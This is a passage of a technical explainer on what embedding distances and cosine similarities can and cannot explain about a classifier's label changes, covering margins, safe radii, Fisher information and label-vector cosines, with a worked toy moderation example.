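# What Embedding Distances Can Explain About a Classifier's Decisions

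## What is an embedding-distance analysis of a classifier's decision?

An embedding-distance analysis is a way of studying why a classifier, a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, gave different labels to two versions of the same input. Modern classifiers turn an input into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, before they pick a label. The analyst changes the input slightly, for example by rewording a sentence or blurring a photograph, then runs both versions through the classifier and measures the distance between their embeddings. If the label changed and the distance is unusually large, analysts often offer the distance as the reason. The method needs only two runs of the model and a short calculation, and it works equally well on images, speech and text. It is less clear how much the distance explains, which depends on how the classifier gets from the input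 to the label.

### From input to label

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, write a neural network as a chain of layers,

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)},$$

where each layer takes the vector that the previous layer produced and computes a new one. The vector that the model computes for an input at a stated layer is the input's *embedding* at that layer, also called its representation. One sentence therefore has as many embeddings as the network has layers.

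The *readout* is the last step of the chain. It turns the final embedding into one score per label, and it does so with a separate vector of weights for each label, the *label vector*. In an ordinary feed-forward network the label vector is a row of the final layer's weight matrix, as *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) notes. In a language model, where every possible next token counts as a label, researchers call it an unembedding. Write $h$ for the final embedding and $w_y$ for the label vector of label $y$. The score of $y$ is the dot product $s_y = w_y \cdot h$: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. (Many readouts also add a constant for each label, the bias.) A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

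$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot h)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot h)}.$$

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, then divides each value by the total so that they sum to one. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, points out that this formula applies to image classifiers such as ResNet and language models such as BERT and GPT-2. Softmax keeps the scores in order, so the label with the highest score also has the highest probability, and that label is the classifier's decision.

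The *margin* measures how clear the decision was. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) defines it as the score of the chosen label minus the score of its strongest rival,

$$m = s_{\hat{y}} - \max_{y \neq \hat{y}} s_y,$$

with $\hat{y}$ for the chosen label. A margin of zero is a tie. Inputs near a tie change label easily. Some text classifiers change their label on an identical text when only the serving conditions differ, and there, *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports, the rate of label changes fell from 30.6% where the gap between the top two probabilities was below 0.01 to 0.18% where it was 0.25 or more.

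Suppose a website runs a content-moderation classifier whose final embedding has only two numbers. Its label weights are $(0, 1)$ and it has no bias. It flags a comment if the score is positive and allows it if the score is negative. A comment with the embedding $(10, 1)$ scores $0 \times 10 + 1 \times 1 = +1$, so the classifier flags it. One set of weights is enough for two labels because only the difference between their scores matters. This is equivalent to giving "allow" the label vector $(0, 0)$, so that its score is always 0. The comment's margin is then 1, and softmax gives "flag" a probability of about 0.73. The first coordinate is ten times larger than the second, but it doesn't affect the score because its weight is zero.

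Real systems are built the same way, but with far longer vectors. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studies safety classifiers that take a text's embedding from a language model and return 1 if the text is toxic and 0 otherwise.

### Measuring how far the embedding moved

Let $h$ be the embedding of the original input and $h'$ the embedding of the changed one, both at the same layer. Their difference, $d = h' - h$, is the *displacement*. It is a vector, so it has a direction as well as a size. An *embedding distance* is any single number that summarises how far apart the two embeddings are. Two are in common use. Euclidean distance is the length of the displacement,

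$$\lVert d \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (h'_i - h_i)^2},$$

and many papers write it as the L2 distance. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings,

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert h' \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity runs from $-1$ to 1. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. One minus the cosine serves as a distance. If a change to the input doubles every coordinate of the embedding, the cosine between the old and new embeddings is 1, while the Euclidean distance between them equals the length of the original vector. The two measures can therefore rank changes differently by size. Neither measure preserves the direction of the displacement.

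Suppose a user of the invented website rewords the comment, and its embedding moves from $(10, 1)$ to $(10, -1)$. The displacement is $(0, -2)$ and the Euclidean distance is 2. The cosine similarity is $99/101$, or about 0.98. The score is now $-1$, so the comment goes through.

An embedding distance should also be reported with the layer at which it was measured, because it can change from one layer to the next. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compared original captions with edited copies in the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For 2,400 edits to a colour, the mean cosine similarity between original and edited captions was 1.000 at the embedding layer, 0.997 at layer 6 and 0.943 at layer 12. For 1,491 edits to a relation, it was still 0.992 at layer 12. Someone who looked only at layer 6 would conclude that the encoder hardly registers either kind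 of edit, which is true of the relation edits but not of the colour edits.

Where in the text the embedding is read also matters. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) compares embeddings in models that answer questions about images. It bases its conclusions mainly on embeddings read at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its answer, because an embedding read after a freely written answer partly reflects that answer's wording. A difference in answers can then by itself increase the distance between embeddings, so the distance would already reflect the outcome that the analyst hopes to explain.

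### The typical study

For each input, the researchers prepare a changed version, usually one that should have the same correct label, such as a paraphrase or a slightly noisy image. Sometimes they instead search for a small edit that does change the label. They run the classifier on both versions and record both labels. A *decision change* occurs when the two labels differ. *iFlip* (2026), which generates label-changing edits, reports the share of inputs with a decision change as its "label flipping rate".

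The researchers then measure the distance between embeddings at a layer they choose. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) does this with chest X-rays. It perturbs an image at a set severity and takes the cosine between the embeddings of the clean and perturbed versions. It also measures how well the classifier's outputs separate diseased from healthy cases in each set of images, but this measure describes the whole set and doesn't show which individual labels changed. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) keeps a finer record, using altered versions of 100 speech inputs. For each altered version, it pairs the size of the change in the network's last block with the change in the scores and the change in the correct label's margin.

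Once they have the labels and distances, the researchers split the pairs by whether the decision changed and compare the average distance in the two groups. If the average is larger in the changed group, they report the difference and explain that the edit disturbed the model's representation, which led to the new label.

*Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* (Arora, Karimi and Flek, 2025) reports how paraphrasing affected the answers of two language models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Llama 2 paraphrased 1,954 multiple-choice questions about social situations in styles meant to match a gender or an age group, and both models then answered them. Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 57.88% on the original questions to 54.63% on the "young" paraphrases. In every style, the paraphrases that the models answered correctly had a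 higher average cosine similarity to their originals than the ones they got wrong. A manual check of the errors that the male and female styles had in common found that bad paraphrasing could account for only about 20% of them. The paper gives "linguistic changes" as the likely reason for the rest.

This work is sensible, but it differs from the template in two ways that matter for the explanation. First, the groups are right and wrong answers, so a question that a model got wrong in both versions counts as an error even though the decision didn't change. Second, the embeddings came from a small sentence encoder trained on paraphrases, not from Llama 2 or Mistral.

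The last step, from comparison to explanation, often consists only of choosing a causal verb. *SIFT* (2026) examines detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, and looks for the features that "actually drive" changes in their verdicts after rewordings that should not have changed them. It correlates candidate features with these changes. A shift in semantic content has the highest correlation, at 0.234, followed by word overlap at 0.187. The magnitude of the hidden state, the listed feature closest to an embedding measure, has a correlation of 0.095 and narrowly misses the usual threshold of statistical significance. These correlations are weak, and even strong ones would not show what drives the changes.

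### Four comparisons that share a name

"Cosine similarity of embeddings" can refer to at least four different measurements, and papers are not always clear about which one they use.

An embedding-distance analysis centres on comparing two inputs in the classifier's own embedding, as the X-ray and speech studies do. The great advantage of this comparison is that the classifier computes the embedding vectors on the way to its label, so a difference between them can in principle affect the output.

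Other work compares an input with a class average, which doesn't require a changed version of the input. *ProME* (2026) averages the embeddings of all the examples in a class, rescales the average to length one, and takes its dot product with the embedding of a single input. The difference between the values for two classes acts as a margin. Some classifiers use this comparison as their decision rule. *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (2026) computes each class's score directly from the input's distance to the class mean.

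An embedding-distance analysis can also compare two label vectors without using any inputs. A cosine of 0.95 between the label vectors for "dog" and "cat" does not show that the model gives the two words similar probabilities. Nielsen proves that for any softmax classifier and any two labels with different label vectors, there are two other classifiers that give the same probabilities as the original on every input, one with a cosine of $-1$ between those labels' vectors and the other with a cosine of 1. This result concerns only label vectors, and Nielsen states that it leaves open whether cosine similarity between the embeddings of inputs is meaningful.

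The last kind of analysis compares two texts in a separate sentence encoder, a model designed to place texts of similar meaning close together. Researchers mostly use it to check their materials. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) rewrote standard American English into five dialects and found cosines above 0.98, against 0.659 to 0.978 for deliberately perturbed or translated versions, which supports the assumption that the dialect versions kept their meaning. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which builds a dataset of hate speech and detoxified rewrites, counts a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine exceeds 0.70, a threshold chosen after looking at a sample. Used this way, the cosine describes the edit. Arora and colleagues' cosines are also of this kind. They can help to show which paraphrases a model handles poorly, but they contain no information about what happened inside the model.

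### Three claims about one distance

Suppose a study makes the central comparison at a stated layer and finds that the pairs with a decision change lie further apart. At least three claims could follow, and each needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the distance *predicts* the decision change, meaning that someone who knows the distance can better guess whether the label changed. An association, in which the two quantities vary together in the observed pairs, is the right kind of evidence for this claim, provided that it also holds in new pairs.

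A stronger claim is that the distance *caused* the change, meaning that if the embedding had moved less and everything else had stayed the same, the classifier would have kept its label. Observed pairs alone are not enough to test this claim. That requires an intervention, in which the experimenter sets a quantity to a chosen value and observes the result.

The strongest claim is that a *named mechanism* produced the change, meaning an identified part of the network that carries the edit's effect to the output in a way one can describe. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) looks for such parts using questions on which a language model's answer changed after a rewording that kept the meaning. Layer by layer, it replaces the model's internal states at the differing positions with those from the original run and counts how often the correct answer returns. It also sets the output of single components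 to zero. A high recovery rate at one layer suggests that the failure is located there, but it doesn't explain what the layer computes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is "a much weaker claim" than identifying the mechanism behind it.

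The modest claim can be true while the stronger ones are false. In the invented moderation classifier, every rewording that makes the second coordinate negative might also happen to shift the first coordinate by a large amount, while other rewordings barely move the embedding. The distance would then predict every changed decision, but nearly all of it would come from the first coordinate, which the readout multiplies by zero.

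## When does a movement of the embedding change the decision?

At the readout, each class's score is the dot product of the final embedding and that class's weight vector. When the embedding moves, the gap between two scores therefore depends only on the component of the movement along the difference between their weight vectors. The rest of the movement adds to the distance but doesn't affect that gap.

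### The margin after a movement

Take an input with the label $\hat{y}$ and a rival label $k$. The gap between their scores is

$$m_k = s_{\hat{y}} - s_k = (w_{\hat{y}} - w_k) \cdot h + (b_{\hat{y}} - b_k),$$

where $b_{\hat{y}}$ and $b_k$ are the biases. The margin is the smallest of these gaps. Write $a_k = w_{\hat{y}} - w_k$ for the difference of the two label vectors. If the embedding moves from $h$ to $h + d$, the biases stay as they were and the new gap is

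$$m'_k = m_k + a_k \cdot d.$$

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) proves this margin identity for language models whose readout stays fixed while further training changes the layers before it. There, new weights move the embedding of a fixed input, but the algebra is the same when the input changes. The identity is exact for a displacement of any size. Label $k$ overtakes $\hat{y}$ when $m'_k$ falls below zero.

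The dot product $a_k \cdot d$ equals $\lVert a_k \rVert \lVert d \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A displacement of any length therefore leaves the gap unchanged if it is perpendicular to $a_k$.

In the invented moderation classifier, $a = (0, 1) - (0, 0) = (0, 1)$. For the rewording that moved the comment from $(10, 1)$ to $(10, -1)$, the identity gives a new gap of $1 - 2 = -1$. Suppose another user rewords the same comment and its embedding moves from $(10, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. The displacement $(-9, 0)$ has a dot product of zero with $a$, so the gap is still 1. The classifier still flags the comment, although the embedding moved four and a half times as far as in the first rewording.

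### The safe radius

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). A displacement of length $\lVert d \rVert$ can therefore shrink the gap to rival $k$ by at most $\lVert a_k \rVert \lVert d \rVert$, and $k$ cannot draw level unless $\lVert d \rVert \geq m_k / \lVert a_k \rVert$. The smallest of these thresholds is the safe radius,

$$R = \min_{k \neq \hat{y}} \frac{m_k}{\lVert a_k \rVert}.$$

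A rival with the same label vector as $\hat{y}$ keeps the same gap wherever the embedding goes, so it drops out of the minimum.

*DeepFool* (2015), which looks for the smallest change that fools an image classifier, described this geometry before the current work on embeddings. For a linear classifier, the points that get the same label form a polyhedron. On each face, that label ties with one other label, and a point's safe radius is its distance to the nearest face.

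The nearest face need not belong to the label with the second-highest score, as Wu notes. Suppose the invented website adds a third label, "send to a human", with the label vector $(-0.5, 4)$. The comment at $(10, 1)$ scores 1 for "flag", 0 for "allow" and $-1$ for "send to a human". The gap between "flag" and "allow" is 1 and their label vectors differ by a vector of length 1, so a tie is a distance of 1 away. The gap between "flag" and "send to a human" is 2, but their label vectors differ by $(0.5, -3)$, which has a length of about 3.04, so a tie with this lowest-scoring label is only about 0.66 away, closer than the tie with "allow".

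The decision at the readout can therefore change only if the embedding moves by at least the safe radius. A move that long may still leave the decision unchanged, depending on its direction. In the two-label version of the example, the safe radius is 1, and the second rewording moved the embedding by 9 without changing the decision.

Long embeddings allow many movements like that. Many language models with eight billion parameters have embeddings of 4,096 numbers. A random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ with any fixed direction, so a random displacement would have to be about 64 times as long as the distance to a given face to reach it. Real edits don't move embeddings at random, and a large vocabulary has many faces. Still, moving several times the safe radius is only weak evidence that the label will change.

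In Wu's measurements, three methods of further training moved the final embeddings of 64 programming problems by 15%, 35% and 39% of their original length. Before the training, the first token of the reference solution had the highest score in 60 of these problems, and it kept the highest score in all 60 under every method. In mathematics, it had the highest score in only 10 problems before the training. It lost first place in 4 of them after a movement of 26%, in 10 after a movement of 64%, and in 9 after a movement of 97%. Ten problems are too few to rank the methods, but the programming results show that embeddings can move by a third of their length without changing which token scores highest.

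### Length and direction

Cosine similarity leaves out changes of length, which raises the question of how much of a Euclidean distance it captures. Let $r = \lVert h' \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$ be the ratio of the new length to the old, and let $c$ be the cosine between the two embeddings. Expanding the square gives $\lVert h' - h \rVert^2 = \lVert h' \rVert^2 + \lVert h \rVert^2 - 2c\,\lVert h' \rVert \lVert h \rVert$. Dividing by $\lVert h \rVert^2$ and regrouping gives

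$$\frac{\lVert h' - h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2} = (r - 1)^2 + 2r(1 - c).$$

The first term comes from a change in the embedding's length and the second from a turn. If only its length changes, $c = 1$ and the second term is zero, and if it only turns, $r = 1$ and the first term is zero. The two movements of the invented comment compare as follows.

| New embedding | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Length part | Direction part | New score | Decision |
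|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(10, -1)$ | 2 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.040 | $-1$ | allow |
| $(1, 1)$ | 9 | 0.77 | 0.738 | 0.064 | $+1$ | flag |

The harmless movement is larger by both measures. Separating length from direction doesn't fix this, because the direction part is also larger in the second row. In this identity, "direction" means how far the embedding turned away from its old position, not whether it turned towards a rival label.

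In Wu's experiments, the direction part made up more than 96% of the squared movement on general mathematics and code texts, so a cosine would have captured most of the distance. The identity holds for each input separately, so inserting the average cosine and average length ratio into it does not give the average distance.

For a readout without biases, the label can't change while the cosine between the original and moved embeddings stays above $\sqrt{1 - R^2 / \lVert h \rVert^2}$. Stretching the embedding multiplies every score by the same positive number and keeps their order, so only a turn can change the decision. The smallest angle that can do so has sine $R / \lVert h \rVert$, which gives the threshold. For the comment at $(10, 1)$, the threshold is about 0.995, so even a cosine of 0.98 doesn't guarantee the same label. The threshold depends on the margin and length of each embedding,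 so no single cosine cut-off is right for all inputs. With biases, even a cosine of exactly 1 doesn't guarantee the same label, because shrinking the embedding reduces the dot products but not the biases.

### From a changed label back to the margin

The argument can also run in reverse, starting from a label that has changed. An October 2026 result in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* does this with the movement of the scores in place of the movement of the embedding. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in all the scores. If the label changed, then the original margin $m$ satisfies

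$$m \leq \sqrt{2}\, \lVert \Delta \rVert.$$

For some rival $k$, the changes in its score and in $\hat{y}$'s score together closed a gap of at least $m$, so $m \leq |\Delta_k| + |\Delta_{\hat{y}}|$. The squares of these two changes add up to at most $\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$, so their absolute values sum to at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$, which gives $m \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$. The constant $\sqrt{2}$ can't be any smaller, because the two sides are equal when the rival gains exactly what $\hat{y}$ loses, every other score stays the same, and the result is a tie.

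The inequality uses only the final scores, so it holds for every classifier that picks the highest score, whatever its layers compute. When a label changes, it implies only that the margin was small relative to the movement. An analyst who sees only the changed label cannot tell whether the margin was tiny and the movement ordinary, or the margin comfortable and the movement huge.

The paper turns the inequality into a guarantee for image classifiers under six mild alterations, such as JPEG compression and a two-degree rotation. On a separate set of 1,000 unlabelled images, it records the largest value of $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$ for each image and takes a threshold that a new image's value should exceed at most 5% of the time. The rule certifies a new image, without altering it, if its margin is above the threshold. Over 84 runs, the rule certified 23.2% of images, and only 0.02%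 of all images were certified and then changed label when altered. It certified 63.5% of images for transformers on STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on the smaller images of CIFAR-10.

The paper also warns against checking that no image with $m > \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$ changed label. The mathematics already guarantees this result, so the check only tests whether the software recorded the scores correctly. The same is true when a study reports that all its decision changes lay outside the safe radius.

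### Earlier layers

Many studies measure distances well before the readout, and the later layers then transform the displacement before it reaches the label vectors. The Jacobian $J$ describes this transformation for small movements. It is a table of partial derivatives, with one entry for how fast each coordinate of the final embedding changes as each coordinate of the earlier one changes. A small displacement $d$ at the earlier layer becomes approximately $Jd$ at the final layer, so

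$$m'_k \approx m_k + a_k \cdot (Jd) = m_k + (J^\top a_k) \cdot d.$$

The vector $J^\top a_k$ now plays the role that $a_k$ played at the readout. Unlike $a_k$, it varies from input to input, because the derivatives in $J$ depend on the embedding's starting point.

Suppose the invented classifier has an earlier layer with the embedding $(u, v)$, and the remaining layers turn it into $(u, uv/10)$. For a comment at $(10, 1)$, the vector $J^\top a$ is $(v/10, u/10) = (0.1, 1)$, so a small step in $v$ changes the score ten times as much as an equal step in $u$. For a comment at $(1, 10)$, the step in $u$ has the larger effect, by the same factor. The approximation can also be badly wrong over a long distance. If the first comment moves to $(-10, -1)$, the formula predicts a score of $1 - 2 - 2 = -3$. The actual score is $(-10)(-1)/10 = 1$, so the classifier still flags the comment.

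When nonlinear layers lie between the embedding and the decision, the ties between labels no longer form flat faces. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the shape of these boundaries in the pixel space of networks trained on CIFAR-10. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. They also found families of perpendicular directions in which the boundary was only slightly further away than at its closest point. A safe radius still exists, but the margin and the label vectors are no longer enough to calculate it, and a search for the nearest boundary gives only an upper bound.

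### Fisher information

The margin identity compares two labels at a time. To measure the effect of a displacement on all the probabilities together, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, p') = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p'(y)},$$

which is zero when the old probabilities $p$ and the new ones $p'$ are identical and positive otherwise. For a small displacement,

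$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, p') \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top F d.$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information of the embedding. The divergence is at its minimum when $d = 0$, so its slope there is zero and the formula has no term proportional to $d$. The first term is therefore quadratic in $d$ and depends on the curvature, $F$.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive the matrix for any layer of a language model as part of a method for steering a model's output by adding vectors to its hidden states. At the final embedding it is the covariance of the label vectors, with each label weighted by its current probability:

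$$H = \sum_y p(y)\, w_y w_y^\top - \bar{w}\bar{w}^\top, \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_y p(y)\, w_y.$$

At an earlier layer, the matrix is $F = J^\top H J$. A direction has a large effect if the later layers map it to a direction along which the label vectors of plausible labels differ.

In the invented two-label example, "flag" has a probability of 0.731 at $(10, 1)$. The only nonzero entry of $F$ is for the second coordinate, and it equals $0.731 \times 0.269 \approx 0.197$. For the displacement $(-9, 0)$, the formula gives a divergence of zero, which is exact. For $(0, -2)$, it gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.197 \times 4 \approx 0.39$, while the true value is 0.46.

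A movement can produce a large divergence without changing the decision. If the comment moved up to $(10, 4)$, the probability of "flag" would rise from 0.73 to 0.98 and the divergence would be 0.51, larger than for the movement that reversed the decision. But moving a comment from $(10, 0.05)$ to $(10, -0.05)$ would change its label with a divergence of about 0.001. Fisher information weights each direction by its effect on the probabilities, but we also need the margin to tell whether the label changes.

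Wang and colleagues measured how much directions differ in their effect on the next token. In GPT-2 Small, the median effective rank of the matrix, the number of directions that carry most of its weight, was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or fewer than about eight directions. The calculation for these two larger models kept only 50 directions, so the result could not have exceeded 1.2%. The calculation for GPT-2 Small was exact and had no such limit, and its result also means that a hidden state can move a long way in most directions with little effect on the next token.

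Like the Jacobian, this measure is local. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* gives the exact relation in terms of the scores. If $\Delta$ is again the change in the scores and $F_z(t)$ is the Fisher matrix of the scores after a fraction $t$ of that change, then, as *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) shows,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, p') = \int_0^1 (1 - t)\, \Delta^\top F_z(t)\, \Delta \, dt.$$

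The half in the local formula comes from holding the matrix at its starting value, since $\int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

Using the Fisher measure only at the starting prompt can be inaccurate even for a one-token edit. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) made 50 versions of each of 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot by replacing a single token. They then checked how well different distances between the input embeddings ranked the changes in the model's next-token probabilities. For the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, the rank correlation was 0.21 for both Euclidean and cosine distance, 0.40 for the Fisher measure at the starting prompt, and 0.84 when they added up the Fisher measure along the straight line between the prompts. Halfway along that line, the measure was typically about 1.6 times its average at the two ends in Qwen3-0.6B, and about four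 times in GPT-2 Small. Euclidean and cosine distance were at a disadvantage because the replacement tokens all lay at nearly the same distance from the originals. The summed Fisher measure is also of limited practical use because, as Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge, running the model on both prompts gives the true change with less computation.

### Equal distances, unequal effects

Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, tested whether displacements of equal length have equal effects on the prediction. For each of 1,800 sentences and 1,000 images, they prepared versions that kept the meaning and versions that changed it. At each layer, they looked for a meaning-preserving version and a meaning-changing version whose displacements from the original differed in length by at most 10%. They added each displacement to the original's hidden states, ran the remaining layers and computed the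 KL divergence from the original prediction. They counted a pair as a mismatch if the meaning-changing displacement produced at least twice the KL divergence of the other.

| Model | Mismatches among matched pairs | Layers with a mismatch | Median ratio of effects, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 24.1% | 32 of 32 | 2.03 to 16.99 |
| Gemma | 17.1% | 28 of 28 | 2.40 to 187.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.6% | 27 of 28 | 2.84 to 7.57 |
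| ViT-B/16 (images) | 11.1% | 12 of 12 | 2.43 to 3.59 |
| LLaMA-3 | 5.8% | 22 of 32 | 2.03 to 4.27 |

If the local formula is roughly right, the small differences in length can't explain the mismatches. Divergence grows with the square of the length, so a 10% difference in length changes the divergence by a factor of at most 1.23. Both versions in a pair start from the same original, so the remaining explanation is the direction of the displacement.

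The ratios are easier to misread than the percentages. Each is a median over mismatched pairs only, so none could be below 2. Most layer medians lie between 2 and 5. Gemma's 187.50 comes from six pairs at one layer, where the meaning-preserving displacement had almost no effect, so the ratio's denominator was close to zero. Tanvir and Zhong advise against reading it as a real gap of that size, and Gemma's next-highest median is 10.91. Mistral's 16.99 comes from its first layer, and none of its other layers exceeds 4.68.

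The percentages vary greatly with depth. At layer 17 of Mistral, 98 of 188 matched pairs were mismatches, while LLaMA-3 had none from layer 21 to layer 29. The count also excludes pairs in which the meaning-preserving displacement had twice the effect, so twofold differences in either direction may be more common than the table shows.

For the language models, Tanvir and Zhong calculated each displacement as a difference between averages over all the tokens in a sentence, then added it to every token's hidden state. An actual rewording moves each token's state differently, so its effect on the output may differ from the effect they measured. The experiment also compares probabilities and does not count how often the most probable next token or image label changed.

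## Is a cosine value a fact about the classifier?

A cosine measured inside a trained network is a fact about that network, since anyone with the weights can recompute it. But it may not be a fact about what the classifier does, because two networks can give every input the same probabilities and have different cosines. In that case, the cosine alone can't explain a decision that both networks make.

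### Shifting every label vector

Nielsen's theorem about label vectors, which allows any two of them a cosine of $-1$ or 1 with no change in the probabilities, has a short proof. Nielsen adds the same vector $c$ to every label vector. The score of label $y$ becomes

$$(w_y + c) \cdot h = s_y + c \cdot h.$$

The extra term $c \cdot h$ is the same for every label, so it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, $\exp(c \cdot h)$, which cancels for every input.

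The shift can, however, change the cosine, because the cosine measures the angle between two vectors at the origin, and the shift moves the vectors relative to the origin. If two labels have different vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, the shift $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)$ places the origin halfway between them, so they point in opposite directions and their cosine is $-1$. The shift $c = w_1 - 2w_2$ turns them into $2(w_1 - w_2)$ and $w_1 - w_2$, which point the same way, so their cosine is $1$.

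Nielsen's example has five labels, two of whose vectors start with a cosine of 0.8. Shifting the vectors can change that cosine to $-1$ or to 1. The vectors below, chosen for easy arithmetic, show the same effect.

| Label | Original vector | After adding $(-1.5, -1.5)$ | After adding $(0, -3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(2, 1)$ | $(0.5, -0.5)$ | $(2, -2)$ |
| B | $(1, 2)$ | $(-0.5, 0.5)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
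| C | $(-2, 1)$ | $(-3.5, -0.5)$ | $(-2, -2)$ |
| D | $(-1, -2)$ | $(-2.5, -3.5)$ | $(-1, -5)$ |
| E | $(0, -2)$ | $(-1.5, -3.5)$ | $(0, -5)$ |
| Cosine of A and B | 0.8 | $-1$ | 1 |

For an input with the embedding $(2, 1)$, labels A and B score 5 and 4 in the original classifier, 0.5 and $-0.5$ after one shift, and 2 and 1 after the other. A's score is 1 higher than B's in all three classifiers, so A's probability stays at 0.73 and B's at 0.27.

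### Centring and fixed lengths

Centring the label vectors, that is, subtracting their average so that they sum to zero, removes the freedom to shift them. The original vectors in the table already sum to zero, so centring either of the shifted sets recovers them and their cosine of 0.8. But Nielsen points out that even after centring, labels with a low cosine can both have a high probability for the same input. Giving all label vectors the same length doesn't prevent this either.

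Suppose a classifier has four labels with the vectors $(3, 1)$, $(-3, 1)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(-3, -1)$, which sum to zero and all have the same length. The cosine between the first two is $-0.8$, which suggests that those labels are near opposites. But for an input with the embedding $(0, 10)$, they both score 10 while the other two score $-10$, so the first two each have a probability of almost exactly one half. For an input with the embedding $(10, 0)$, the first label scores 30 and the second scores $-30$. Because the two labels are tied on one input and far apart on another, no single number for the pair could describe both cases.

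The value of $-0.8$ isn't unique. If we multiply the second coordinate of every label vector by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every embedding by 10, all the scores stay the same, and the label vectors still sum to zero and have equal lengths. But the cosine between the two rescaled label vectors, $(3, 10)$ and $(-3, 10)$, is about 0.83.

### What the cosines of label vectors do determine

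Cosines reveal more about some classifiers than others. A sigmoid classifier decides on each label separately, so an input can receive several labels or none. If it has no biases, it assigns label $y$ whenever $w_y \cdot h$ is positive. *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026) shows that the cosines between all pairs of label vectors then determine which combinations of labels are possible. This is because the cosines fix the arrangement of the vectors except for their lengths and a rotation or reflection of the whole, none of which affects which combinations of signs the products $w_y \cdot h$ can take.

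Two labels with a cosine of $-1$ can never occur together, and two with a cosine of 1 always do. Any value in between allows all four combinations of the two labels, so for a single pair, cosines of 0.8 and $-0.8$ allow the same combinations. Cosines are more informative when there are more labels than dimensions. If three label vectors of equal length lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, they sum to zero, so their scores also sum to zero. The scores can't all be positive, so no input can receive all three labels.

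A softmax classifier instead ranks its labels, placing label $y$ above label $k$ when $(w_y - w_k) \cdot h$ is positive. Its rankings therefore depend on the differences between label vectors, where the earlier decisions depended on the vectors themselves. Nielsen and Grivas find that we need the cosines between all these differences to know which rankings are possible. Their poster shows two softmax models with the same cosines between label vectors, one of which can never rank the third class first.

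Two classifiers can have the same cosines between their label vectors but rank the labels differently. Suppose both have the label vectors $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and the third label's vector is $(2, 2)$ in the first classifier and $(1, 1)$ in the second. The cosines are identical because $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ point the same way. In the first classifier, an input at $(1, 1)$ gives the third label a score of 4 and the others 2 each. In the second, the third label's score is always the average of the other two, so it can tie for the highest score but never exceed both of the others. If we subtract each of the other label vectors from the third, the cosine between the two differences is 0 in the first classifier and $-1$ in the second. These differences also determine the margin, so the vectors that matter for a decision are the ones whose angles carry information about the rankings.

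### From labels to inputs

Nielsen's theorem doesn't apply directly to the embeddings of inputs. Adding $c$ to every embedding changes the score of label $y$ by $w_y \cdot c$, which differs from label to label and so generally changes the probabilities. A readout can cancel this change only if it has biases, by lowering each label's bias by $w_y \cdot c$.

A different transformation works for every readout. Multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $A$ and every label vector by the transpose of its inverse. The two matrices cancel in the score:

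$$(A^{-\top} w_y) \cdot (A h) = w_y \cdot h.$$

In the invented moderation classifier, suppose that an engineer divides the first coordinate of every embedding by 10. The label vector for "flag" is $(0, 1)$ and needs no adjustment, so every comment keeps its score. The two rewordings of the comment at $(10, 1)$ now look like this:

| New embedding, original version | Cosine | New embedding, rescaled version | Cosine | Decision in both |
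|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(10, -1)$ | 0.98 | $(1, -1)$ | 0 | allow |
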